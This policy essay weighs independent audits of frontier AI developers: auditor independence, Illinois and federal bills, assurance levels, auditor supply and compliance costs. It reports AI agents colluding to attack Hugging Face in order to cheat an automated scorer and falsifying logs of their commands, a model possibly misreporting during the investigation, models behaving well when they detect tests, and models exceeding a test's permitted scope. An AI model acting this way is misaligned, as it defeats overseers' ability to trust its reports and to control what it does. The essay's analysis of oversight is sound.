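In January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The dam belonged to the mining company Vale. Four months earlier another German certifier, TÜV SÜD, had declared it stable. (It is a separate company from TÜV Rheinland.)

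Engineers measure the stability of such a dam by its safety factor, which is its strength divided by the load on it. A value below 1 means collapse. TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated 1.09 for a sudden failure of the kind that later occurred, but experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. According to Brazilian investigators, one of the engineers wrote in an email that Vale would press them to sign. Another consultancy refused to certify the dam that September, and Vale turned to TÜV SÜD instead. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse.

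This is the clearest case of a company shopping for a lenient inspector, and it also shows why an audit firm's size offers limited protection. TÜV SÜD had billions of euros in annual revenue and a reputation to protect, but its local team had to deal with Vale. Brazil responded mainly by banning dams of that design, which removes the danger but does not make inspectors more independent.

### Independence rules for AI auditors

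The evidence is relevant to four choices in any audit law: who selects the auditor, who pays, who re-checks the work, and who is liable for a false report. The Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act bill in Congress and the White House accord differ mainly on the last two. The bill has separate rules for yearly compliance audits and for the licensed verifiers that would assess the largest developers.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier | White House accord |
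|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The developer | The developer | The developer, from firms the Commerce Department has licensed | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer; the fee may not depend on the result | The developer; the fee may not depend on the result | The bill's rules on verifiers do not say | No rule |
| Who re-checks | Nobody has to | Nobody has to | The department may order a new assessment at any time | Nobody has to |
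| Who is liable | Fines fall on the developer | Fines fall on the developer | The verifier can lose its licence but is immune from most lawsuits | No rule |

All three let the developer choose its auditor, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat and at Brumadinho. Random assignment would be better, but it needs a pool of competent auditors. Until one exists, a law could require developers to hire auditors for fixed terms of several years and to explain publicly why they dismissed one. American companies already have to announce a change of financial auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the previous one. The accord is the weakest of the three because it does not even define independence.

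Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but the auditor still hopes for next year's contract. In Gujarat, a central fund paid the auditor, and Anthropic has suggested something similar for AI. Such a fund need not cost developers more, because it could collect the same fees they would otherwise pay auditors directly. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules would have to cover verifiers' sources of income, so the Commerce Department might be able to limit how much of a verifier's income comes from one client.

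Repeating some of the auditor's work is probably the most useful addition, because it raises the chance of exposing a false report without waiting for a disaster. With only about five developers, a public agency could repeat part of every audit. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let officials order a new assessment of a very large developer to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. It does not require a different verifier, and a firm is unlikely to expose its own false report, but Congress could easily add that requirement. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

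Illinois has no such re-check. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as checks against a company's own standards, which should be fairly easy to repeat. Developers must keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A court could therefore examine the report after an accident, but the audit would already have failed.

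**Liability.** If exposure also brings a penalty $L$, the honesty condition becomes

$$b \le q\left(\frac{\delta\pi}{1-\delta} + L\right)$$

With the earlier figures, a $10 million penalty would raise the auditor's limit from $3.6 million to $5.6 million. The FRONTIER Act keeps $L$ low. It bars verifiers from knowingly misleading anyone in a report, but its verification section sets fines only for developers. The few lawsuits it allows against verifiers would require clear and convincing evidence.

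Congress could keep the protection from lawsuits and still fine verifiers for false reports. Officials could re-check a report to prove it was false, and the fine could be large enough to deter false reports without bankrupting a verifier that made an honest mistake.

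## Whether competent auditors for frontier AI can exist in time

Fines can deter auditors from lying, but they can't make them competent. NetChoice and other trade groups say Illinois has ordered audits that nobody knows how to do. They could be right if auditors lack any of four things: standards to audit against, skilled people, access to the companies, or tests that measure what matters. Auditors lack all four to some degree, but these problems are much less serious for an auditor who checks whether a company kept its promises than for one who has to judge whether a model is safe.

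### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for frontier AI audits in January 2026. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit of a single model can be accurate and still mislead. A developer runs many models at once, including internal versions with fewer restrictions than the public product. It can loosen a safety filter or give a model new tools the day after an audit ends. It may also protect its public product well but leave its model weights easy to steal.

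The plan sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence the result deserves.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
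| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems in anything not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
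| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, confirms that customers are using the model that was tested, and checks whether managers followed their own release rules. These checks could expose carelessness or cherry-picked results, but probably not a company determined to deceive. AAL-4 would provide the kind of confidence that governments want from an arms-control treaty.

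Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for these audits, and several contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, so they have some incentive to be optimistic. But they concede that, when they wrote, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

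The Illinois audit does not match any single level. The auditor needs internal records and interviews, as at AAL-2, but does not have to test a model. A licensed verifier under the federal FRONTIER Act would also need to do technical testing, because it would have to decide whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. The trade groups' objection is therefore much stronger against that bill than against the Illinois law.

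### What standards exist

An auditor needs rules for conducting an audit and criteria for the company to meet. The rules are fairly well developed. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has long had standards for examining subjects other than financial accounts, and accountants already use them to report on companies' computer security. A group of AI evaluators has also written a standard, AEF-1, which covers independence, access and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

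The criteria are much less developed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on the federal AI Risk Management Framework and on ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company can meet ISO 42001 by assigning responsibilities and reviewing its risks properly, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI.

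Illinois avoids this problem by using the Act and each company's own framework as the audit criteria. A competent accounting firm with some technical help could probably do such an audit today.

### Who does the work now

*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, the best-known independent evaluator, lists at least 15 METR assessments between March 2023 and September 2026. At least 12 had the developer's cooperation, or about three or four a year. If five developers fell into the FRONTIER Act's top tier, they would need at least ten reports a year in total, so METR could not meet the demand alone at anything close to its past pace.

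Other non-profits and companies have narrower specialities. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive people or resist control, Transluce examines how AI systems behave, and Goodfire tries to work out what happens inside them. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, and few had looked at how a company made decisions.

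Government institutes in the United States and Britain have sometimes seen more, including models' written reasoning and internal documents. But this access depends on voluntary agreements, such as those described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, so a developer could withdraw.

Accounting and security firms have the opposite strengths. They know how to test internal controls, document evidence and manage confidential information, but few of their staff could tell whether a test for bioweapons knowledge was any good. Desai points to a new joint service from the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance business. It combines a SOC 2 examination, the accountants' standard review of a company's data security, with technical tests of AI agents that auditors repeat every three months. The service is useful to a business that wants to buy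 a customer-service agent, but it was not designed to find out whether a frontier model could escape its developer's control.

No single type of firm has all the skills needed, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for each part of the job. The work may require few people. If each of five developers needed a standing team of 30, the country would need 150 auditors. They would be hard to recruit, though, because many of the best candidates work for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, and suggest training university researchers to enlarge the pool.

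### What outsiders get to see

The best-documented case of outside access followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They interviewed nine researchers and read or searched about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

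This access let them reconstruct events that nobody could have reconstructed from outside. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could cheat it. Some had also learned to falsify the record of which commands they ran, and roughly 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

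OpenAI had planned for METR to visit for two days and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. An auditor who accepted that batch could not have known how much was missing. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and shared almost 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. The team concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity.

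OpenAI still set the limits of the investigation. The investigators could answer only seven agreed questions, which did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and repair plans were adequate. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public and allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR reported that, apart from redactions it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

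METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry had affected some of its wording choices. So even an unpaid investigator can have a reason to be gentle if its next investigation depends on an invitation. A legal right to see the evidence, like the one in Illinois, would weaken that reason.

The investigation also tested whether AI could ease the shortage of auditors by reading transcripts for them. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. One of these AI assistants overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR could not rule out that the model had lied. Using AI made it possible to complete the investigation in six days, but the investigators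 then had to check the AI as well.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors depend on employees who are willing to talk. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had fired the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR.

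Korbak said OpenAI had told him in person, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, access she had received for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

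Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish, and the reasons for these dismissals may differ from person to person. Whatever the reasons, employees who don't know what they may tell an auditor will probably say less. Lawmakers could help by protecting staff who answer an auditor's questions in good faith.

OpenAI continued to work with METR. On 16 November it announced a pilot that places staff from METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months there, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they may publicly explain the limits of their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

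In September Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. Many safety researchers told NPR that the pilot fell far short of this promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo's four months at least approach the length of an AAL-2 audit. The pilot shows that a developer can let outsiders in for months if it wants to, which weakens the claim that adequate access is impossible.

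### Tests that a model can recognise

Better access doesn't help much if the tests measure the wrong thing, and the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that they often do. One reason is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information. One model's rate of covert actions across a range of tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often referred to the possibility of being in a test, and the researchers found that this made covert actions less likely, so they could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

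Let $m$ be how often a model misbehaves when it thinks a situation is real, and $a$ the share of tests in which it suspects a test and therefore behaves well. The auditor then sees

$$\text{observed rate} = (1-a)\,m$$

If the model misbehaves 2 percent of the time in real situations but recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves well in them, the auditor will see misbehaviour in only 0.2 percent of tests. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs about 1,500 tests instead of 150. If the model recognises every test, no number is enough. Auditors can't simply correct for this, because a model may suspect a test without showing it in what it writes.

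One remedy is to study what models do in real work. Apollo's pilot will look for attempts to undermine control while OpenAI's staff are using the models, which an evaluator outside the company could not do. This still requires evaluators to follow a model's reasoning. METR's reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack would have been far more difficult without readable reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

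Testing can also cause harm. On 3 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had exceeded the permitted scope of a routine cybersecurity test. If this can happen at an experienced government institute, legislators should not expect an ordinary audit firm to run such tests safely, and Illinois does not ask auditors to run them.

The measurement problem is the most serious of the four, and a deadline won't solve it. It is a good reason not to treat an audit as proof that a model is safe, but auditors should still check whether a company ran the tests it promised, secured its model weights and told the truth about its results.

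### Whether a mandate creates auditors

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the talent for independent verification already exists at groups such as METR and Apollo, at security companies and at large audit firms. They think the work still needs a system that requires and rewards it. They support the FRONTIER Act, which they expect to create a market for it. Both have a stake in the idea, since Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, and Gillian Hadfield helped develop the theory of regulatory markets.

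American financial auditing is a partial precedent. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling new securities to the public to publish accounts certified by an independent accountant. The next year, the Securities Exchange Act created the SEC and let it require audited annual reports. The two laws gave accountants a guaranteed market, and the profession grew much larger over the following decades.

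The auditing profession's written standards came later. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, did not exist. Its auditors had not checked that the stock was in the warehouses, because customary practice did not require it. The profession made such checks standard in 1939. In 1941 the SEC began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", the same phrase that NetChoice now says makes the Illinois law impossible to follow. Auditors worked under that requirement for seven years before accountants formally adopted a written set of standards in 1948.

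Financial auditing is a weaker precedent when it comes to the supply of auditors. New York had licensed certified public accountants since 1896, and by 1926 more than 80 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had their accounts audited, so the securities laws expanded an existing profession. Frontier AI has a few small auditing organisations and some large firms that are new to the subject. The McKesson fraud also shows the danger of starting with weak methods, since investors trusted audits that had missed that a fifth of the company's reported assets did not exist.

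A closer parallel to the Illinois audit is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required auditors to report on listed companies' internal controls under standards that its new oversight board had yet to issue. Accountants already had an older standard for such reports to work from. The board finished its own in 2004, and large companies began to comply that November. A firm date and a body responsible for the standard had produced results in about two years. Regulators repeatedly postponed the same requirement for smaller companies until Congress permanently exempted them in 2010, so it never took effect for them.

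Illinois's first audits can start no earlier than January 2028, almost 18 months after the governor signed SB 315, which gives firms time to hire specialists and run trials. But Illinois has made nobody responsible for writing the missing standards. California's agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating auditors, so Illinois developers may have to choose their first auditors before California has approved any. Both states would benefit if California published a draft a year early. Massachusetts' proposed start in January 2027 leaves much less time, and the trade groups' objection to it is reasonable.

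### Whether insurers could supply the demand

Insurance could create a market for audits without a mandate, as it did for boilers. Suppose a business wants $10 million of cover for an AI agent. An insurer that knows little about the agent assumes a 2 percent yearly chance of a total loss, so it must charge at least $200,000 a year. If the insurer lowers its estimate to 0.5 percent after an audit, the minimum falls to $50,000, and the business saves up to $150,000 a year. Businesses would then have a reason to prefer audited agents, and perhaps to ask whether anyone had audited the underlying models. The AIUC's certification is an attempt to build this kind of market.

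Catastrophes are different because an insurer pays only up to the limit of its policy. If a developer has $500 million of cover and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $500,000. The insurer has no reason to spend more than that on prevention, even though society would gain from spending up to 200 times as much.

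Brundage and colleagues also expect insurance to help most with the everyday risks of using AI systems, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Freedman and Hadfield think insurers can't price catastrophic AI risk until they have independent evidence about it. They expect verification to come before insurance, so insurers are unlikely to create demand for the first frontier audits.

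## What mandatory oversight costs, and who bears it

If insurers don't create demand for frontier audits, a mandate would have to create it, and developers would pay for the audits. NetChoice testified to Illinois legislators that compulsory audits would divert money from research, deter investors and hurt start-ups most, but it gave no figures.

The prediction combines four costs. Companies pay for staff, paperwork and inspectors. A finished product may have to wait for approval, and meanwhile the company loses sales and customers go without it. Some projects never begin because approval looks too expensive or uncertain. If the burden drives small companies out, the remaining companies face less competition and may raise their prices. A yearly audit mainly imposes the first cost, while a licence can impose all four.

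Economists have measured the costs of regulating medicines, medical devices, privacy and labour. Most of the rules they studied were stricter than the American AI laws or covered far more companies.

### New medicines after 1962

Applications to the FDA were getting longer before the 1962 law required proof that a new medicine worked. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the drug maker Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

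Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to count the medicines that never arrived. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to the years before it. In simplified form,

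$$n_t = k\,(N^*_t - N_{t-1})$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of new drugs in year $t$, $N^*_t$ is the number of formulas companies would like to have on the market, and $N_{t-1}$ is the number already there. Companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year, so $k$ was about 0.67. The model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law. A comparison with Britain supported this conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for each British one in 1960–61 but only 0.52 in 1966–71.

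Losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if the drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned the truth, but it hardly did. By his estimates, which Seidman summarises, the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300 million to $400 million through fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

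The FDA replied in 1973 that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years, so most of the drugs that no longer reached the market were no great loss. Peltzman answered that the agency's ratings were subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant fall in important new drugs. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, adds that drugs the American Medical Association considered ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before. In 1974 the director of the FDA's drug bureau retracted the agency's statements denying a "drug lag" behind other countries.

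The bigger weakness is that Peltzman measures a drug's value by doctors' purchases. A doctor who sees a few dozen patients recover can't easily tell whether the drug cured them, so steady sales may show only that doctors never found out. The FDA's later review, which judged almost a third of the older drugs ineffective, suggests that this happened often. The model also uses only 15 years of data, and drug introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law. The 1973 article also doesn't count any gain in safety.

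Even so, the law probably reduced the number of useful new drugs. An AI licence that made developers prove safety before release could have a similar effect. A compliance audit is much less likely to, because the developer can release the model whatever the auditor thinks.

Licensing officials also have a reason to be too cautious. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said the agency could not find one congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. An AI agency would probably face the same imbalance for catastrophic risks. But it would hear complaints from the developer and from customers waiting for a new model, whereas patients rarely know about a drug that nobody developed.

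### Waiting for approval

Ariel Dora Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 7.2 months longer in FDA review than later ones, an increase of 34 percent. That implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for its followers. Stern estimated the cost of the delay at $6.7 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, on top of the average $94 million needed to bring such a device to market. Private companies with revenue under $500 million made 14 percent of the follow-on devices but only 7 percent of the pioneers.

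The technology's novelty explained little of the delay, and uncertainty about procedure seems to have mattered more. In an earlier version of the study, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 percent once the FDA had spelled out what an application should contain. Stern's cost figure is a rough calculation, and small companies may avoid pioneering devices for other reasons, such as the expense of developing them. But the finding about procedure supports NetChoice's complaint about missing standards, and it suggests that legislators could avoid much of the delay for AI by publishing criteria before a mandate begins.

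A legal deadline may not prevent delay either. In 1984, Congress told the FDA to decide on generic drug applications within 180 days, but provided no way to enforce the limit. By 2015, Mulligan reports, the median approval took 42 months. OpenAI's plan to let a developer release its model when the government misses a deadline would prevent such a backlog, but it would also let some models be released untested.

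Loosening the rules can lead companies to develop more new products. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compares types of medical device that the FDA moved to lighter regulation with types it did not. Companies produced more and better new devices in the deregulated groups, with the largest gains among small and inexperienced companies. More companies entered, and prices for the related procedures fell. Rogers estimates that deregulating 2,500 other device types could be worth up to $55 billion a year if the same relationship holds.

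The study's finding may not hold for AI, because the FDA chose established devices whose risks it already understood. Frontier models are newer, and their risks are less well understood. The study better supports relaxing AI rules as evidence of safety builds up than having no rules at the start.

Companies' own complaints about delay are weaker evidence. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that until recently the claim that Europe's newer device rules reduced innovation rested largely on companies' own reports. It also describes a cost that matters less for AI. A patent runs from the day of filing, so a long assessment shortens the time a device maker has without competition. An AI developer loses its advantage when a rival releases something better, which may take only a few months.

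### Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It covered almost every business that handled Europeans' personal data, including very small ones, so it is a useful test of a digital rule that mostly ignores company size.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47 percent. The researchers also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

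Many of the missing apps would have been popular. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell almost as much as the total, because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose 32 percent of their consumer surplus (the value they get from apps beyond what they pay), not counting the value of better privacy.

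The study's main problem is that it has no group of unaffected apps for comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps from European developers disappeared, as did 38 to 50 percent of those from six other countries, including India and Japan. This may be because the law also applied to foreign companies with European users, but a worldwide change in the app business could also explain it. Google removed more than 700,000 apps in 2017 for breaking its policies, and Apple began rejecting apps built from commercial templates that year.

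Even so, the GDPR probably caused many of the exits, though perhaps not all. Exits jumped to 600,000 in the quarter when it took effect, and apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within three months as those that did not.

This finding doesn't transfer easily to frontier developers. A hobbyist may abandon an app that earns $500 a year to avoid a $2,000 legal bill, but a company that has spent $100 million on a model won't abandon it over a bill that size. The finding is more relevant to laws that cover everyone who builds or uses an AI product, as some state bills would.

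Privacy rules also affected competition. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 popular websites used. A week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15 percent for EU residents. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 percent.

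The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The concentration index, calculated with market shares in percent, is 10,000 for a monopoly and 100 for a market of 100 equal companies. For all suppliers together, it rose from 146 to 171, which is still very low, partly because the figure combines many different kinds of service. This overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, but concentration remained higher among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

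A similar effect could hurt AI start-ups even if the law exempts them. A bank worried about its own liability may prefer a model from an audited company, so a start-up might have to pay for an audit to win the contract. That expense would result more from customers' caution than from the law.

### A size threshold in France

Exempting small companies may discourage some of them from growing past the size limit. French labour law adds many duties when a company reaches 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that companies just below 50 employees were less likely to innovate, and that their innovation increased less when demand for their products grew. An earlier version of the study estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4 percent.

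Aghion and colleagues used patents to track innovation and found harm only to small improvements. They explain that a company with a radical idea expects to grow far beyond 50 employees, so it has no reason to stop just short of that number. The national figure depends on their economic model, and patents miss innovations that companies keep secret, as AI developers often do. The cost of labour rules also rises as a company hires more people, unlike most of the cost of an audit.

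A frontier developer is like the company with the radical idea. It needs billions of dollars in sales to repay its investors, so it is unlikely to hold its sales at $490 million to avoid an audit. A slower-growing company that sells specialised models might limit its sales for that reason.

### What inspection can give back

Rules can also increase sales, as Peltzman acknowledged in a footnote. If many drugs don't work, buyers want an independent opinion, but a private evaluator can't easily stop people from using its findings without paying. If drug companies pay for the evaluation, buyers may not trust it. A public certificate could solve both problems, and the added demand could outweigh the cost of compliance.

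Something like this happened to restaurants in Los Angeles County, which from 1998 had to display their grades from public hygiene inspections. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hygiene improved and that revenue rose by about 6 percent at restaurants with an A. They also reported a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. A 2019 reanalysis by Daniel Ho and colleagues challenged the health result, because a salmonella outbreak in southern California had raised admissions before the grades began. The effect on customers is therefore better established than the effect on illness.

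There is better evidence of a safety benefit for workplace inspections. In California, they reduced injuries without detectable job losses, though a later federal trial found a smaller effect.

Trusted certificates could help AI companies sell products to hospitals and banks that worry about errors or data leaks. Certificates that covered only catastrophic risks would help sales less, because most of the people they protected would not be customers.

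### What the AI rules might cost

The best-known cost estimates are for the EU's AI Act. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the draft Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs are between 5 and 9 percent of the system's value. The figures came from consultants who listed the tasks involved and multiplied the hours by typical wages. They also estimated that a company without a quality-management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

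The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, published much higher estimates the same year. It warned that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, and that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study replied that the think tank had counted far too much AI spending as high-risk in its total, and that many companies already had quality systems. But a start-up making its first hiring tool may well not have one. The Act offers small companies simpler paperwork and lower fees but does not exempt them from the high-risk rules.

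None of these figures covers frontier models, because the EU added the chapter on them later. Estimates for the American laws are scarce. California's fiscal analyses of SB 53 covered the state's costs, not the developers'. For New York's RAISE bill, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used several language models in 2025 to estimate the work required in the first year. The estimates ranged from roughly 1,000 to 2,800 hours. At $300 an hour, that is $300,000 to $840,000, or less than 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer at the bill's $500 million threshold. Estimates from language models are weak evidence. California's disclosure duties probably require a similar amount of work.

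An audit would probably cost more. If an Illinois compliance audit took ten people three months, and each person cost $500,000 a year, the auditor's work would cost $1.25 million. If the developer spent the same amount on its own staff's time, the total would be $2.5 million. The FRONTIER Act would require continuing assessment of the largest developers. At the same rates, a full-time team of 30 would cost $15 million a year, or $30 million including the developer's staff time.

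| Developer | Assumed yearly cost | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| At the Illinois threshold, $500 million in revenue | $2.5 million | 0.5% |
| At the FRONTIER Act's top-tier minimum, about $1.7 billion a year | $30 million | 1.8% |
| OpenAI, about $13 billion in 2025 | $30 million | 0.2% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent, $350 billion in 2024 | $30 million | Under 0.01% |

For a company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, the minimum for the top tier, $30 million is about 0.9 percent of average yearly AI spending. Paying it would be a nuisance but would not end the company's research.

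These guesses could easily be too low, as official estimates were for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The SEC expected the Act's rules on internal controls to cost companies an average of about $91,000 a year. In a 2005 survey by an association of finance executives, 217 companies reported an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. These companies were larger than average, and their executives had a reason to complain, but the reported cost was about 48 times the SEC's estimate. If an AI audit cost ten times as much as assumed here, a developer at the Illinois threshold would spend 5 percent of its revenue on it.

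Financial audits also cost small companies more relative to their revenue. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office reported that companies worth up to $75 million typically paid $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. NetChoice is therefore right that fixed compliance costs are harder on small companies, though this applies only to those the law covers.

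### Whom the thresholds reach

Most start-ups are nowhere near the American computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At $2 an hour for each chip, reaching the threshold costs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}\times 3{,}600}\times \$2 \approx \$140\text{ million}$$

Newer chips do the same work for less money, but the cost is still far beyond the means of a company that raised $10 million to build a legal assistant on someone else's model. The heavier duties in the state laws apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in revenue.

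Open-weight models have often fallen below the American threshold too. Training computation is roughly six times the number of weights active for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. By this formula, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024. DeepSeek-V3, released later that year, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The table applies the main thresholds to these models and to three imaginary companies. For the EU, it shows only the rules on systemic risk.

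| Developer | State laws' heavier duties | FRONTIER Act yearly audit | Anthropic's proposal | EU systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that builds on another company's model without retraining it | No | No | No | No |
| New laboratory with a 10²⁶-plus model, $2 billion in yearly AI spending and no revenue | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory with a 10²⁶-plus model, $600 million in yearly revenue and $1 billion in yearly AI spending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
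| Meta, if Llama 3.1 were its largest model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek, if V3 were its largest model | No | No | No | Not by computing power alone |

The new laboratory would still have some basic duties in the United States, such as publishing a report with each model. Amodei's proposal would apply to it in full because of its spending alone. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the EU's documentation rules, unless their model poses a systemic risk.

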